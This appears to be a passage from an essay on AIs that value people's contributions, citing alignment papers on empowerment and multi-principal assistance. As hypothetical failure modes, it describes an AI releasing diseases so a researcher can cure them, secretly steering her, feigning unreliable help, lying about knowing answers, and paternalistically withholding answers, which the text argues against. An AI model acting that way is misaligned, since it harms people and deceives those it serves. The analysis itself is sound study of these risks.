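An AI that valued people's contributions might create problems for them to solve. In the worked example, contributing adds 4 and the delay subtracts 2. Suppose the 2 covers all the harm a disease does while the researcher looks for a cure. Each disease she cures then leaves the total 2 higher than if the disease had never existed. An AI that maximised the total would release new diseases for as long as she could cure them.

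Similarly, in another of Conitzer's memoirs, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and drop them beside the colonies. Some ants get eaten before the humans can act. The ants would be horrified if they knew, but they can't understand what an anteater farm is. People might likewise fail to notice that a much more intelligent AI was inventing their problems.

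Designers could tell the AI to count a contribution only if the need would have existed anyway. This rules out breeding anteaters, but it might still let the AI ignore an epidemic it could easily prevent. To avoid this, the AI would have to prevent harm first and consider people's wish to contribute only when dealing with the needs that remained.

An AI could also fail more subtly, by disguising its help. If secret steering cut the researcher's search from three years to one, the loss from the delay might fall from 2 to about 0.7. An AI that counted her belief that she had contributed would score steering at 3.3 and holding back at 2. If it counted only what she had actually contributed, steering would lose much of its advantage.

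Yudkowsky considers whether an AI could pretend that its help was unreliable, so that people would keep trying, and then help them anyway when things went badly. He says this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke as chairs of the US Federal Reserve. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he thinks people can want to really steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

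If an honest AI tells the researcher that it has the answer, it may spoil her search, but if it says it doesn't know, it is lying. It could avoid both by asking whether she wants help before it works on the problem. An AI so capable that it saw the answer as soon as she described the disease couldn't do this, but it could agree with her beforehand never to volunteer solutions, so that she couldn't infer from its silence whether it had one.

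### People who want the answer

Suppose the AI makes the same offer to 100 researchers, half of whom value contributing. On the earlier figures, 35 decline, including five who care only about the cure. The other 65 accept, including 20 who value contributing. Some of those 20 may have given in to temptation, and the AI might be inclined to protect them from their own choice.

The AI shouldn't withhold the answer from the people who value contributing, because it can't tell them apart from the other 45. Withholding it from everyone who accepted it would give the people who value contributing 40 points but take 90 from the others. It would also be insulting. Parents may refuse to tie a child's shoelaces so that the child learns, but an AI has no such authority over an adult, who may have a deadline or no interest in learning the task.

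If the AI wrongly holds back the answer, the researcher can ask again and loses only a few minutes, but she can't forget an answer it should have held back. This is a reason to begin with a hint when the AI is unsure and the matter isn't urgent, provided it gives the full answer as soon as she asks.

The AI could also ask people later whether they were happy with how much it was doing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how AI disempowers people in real use, suggests regular check-ins like this. It warns that people may gradually come to depend on an assistant they have mixed feelings about. A check-in would give the researcher a chance to say if she felt this way, though by then she might be too used to the help to want to give it up.

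### People who disagree

An AI can give one student the answer to a homework problem and another a hint, but it can't do this with the Riemann hypothesis, because once someone has proved it, nobody else can be the first.

Helping one person can therefore reduce what others can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in simple simulated worlds, where an assistant moved boxes to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They compared the bystander's influence with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the assistant's objective made a large difference.

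Adding more people to the objective is difficult. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that earlier work lacked a way to combine several people's empowerment, and tries to provide one.

People may also misrepresent what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that theorems about voting apply to an AI that serves many people, so some of them may gain by misleading it. A mathematician could exaggerate how much she would suffer if an AI solved her favourite problem. In the paper's game, people show what they want by choosing among options before the AI does, so anyone who lies has to choose something worse for themselves. The paper examines how far this discourages lying. Similarly, a mathematician who turns down help she could really use gives better evidence of what she wants than one who signs a petition.

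Even if everyone is honest, the AI needs a way to settle the disagreement. Adding up everyone's preferences could let many people with mild curiosity outvote the few who have spent their lives on a problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that in some cases the people most affected should have more weight, or even a veto. Those people may be a dozen specialists in the case of an obscure conjecture, but for malaria they are the patients, who would want the cure at once.

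Mathematicians could publish a list of problems they want AI to leave alone for ten years. Engineers who needed one of the solutions would object, and so would mathematicians who mainly wanted to know the answer. The list would also work only if every company with a capable model respected it, since any one of them could solve the problems before the mathematicians did.
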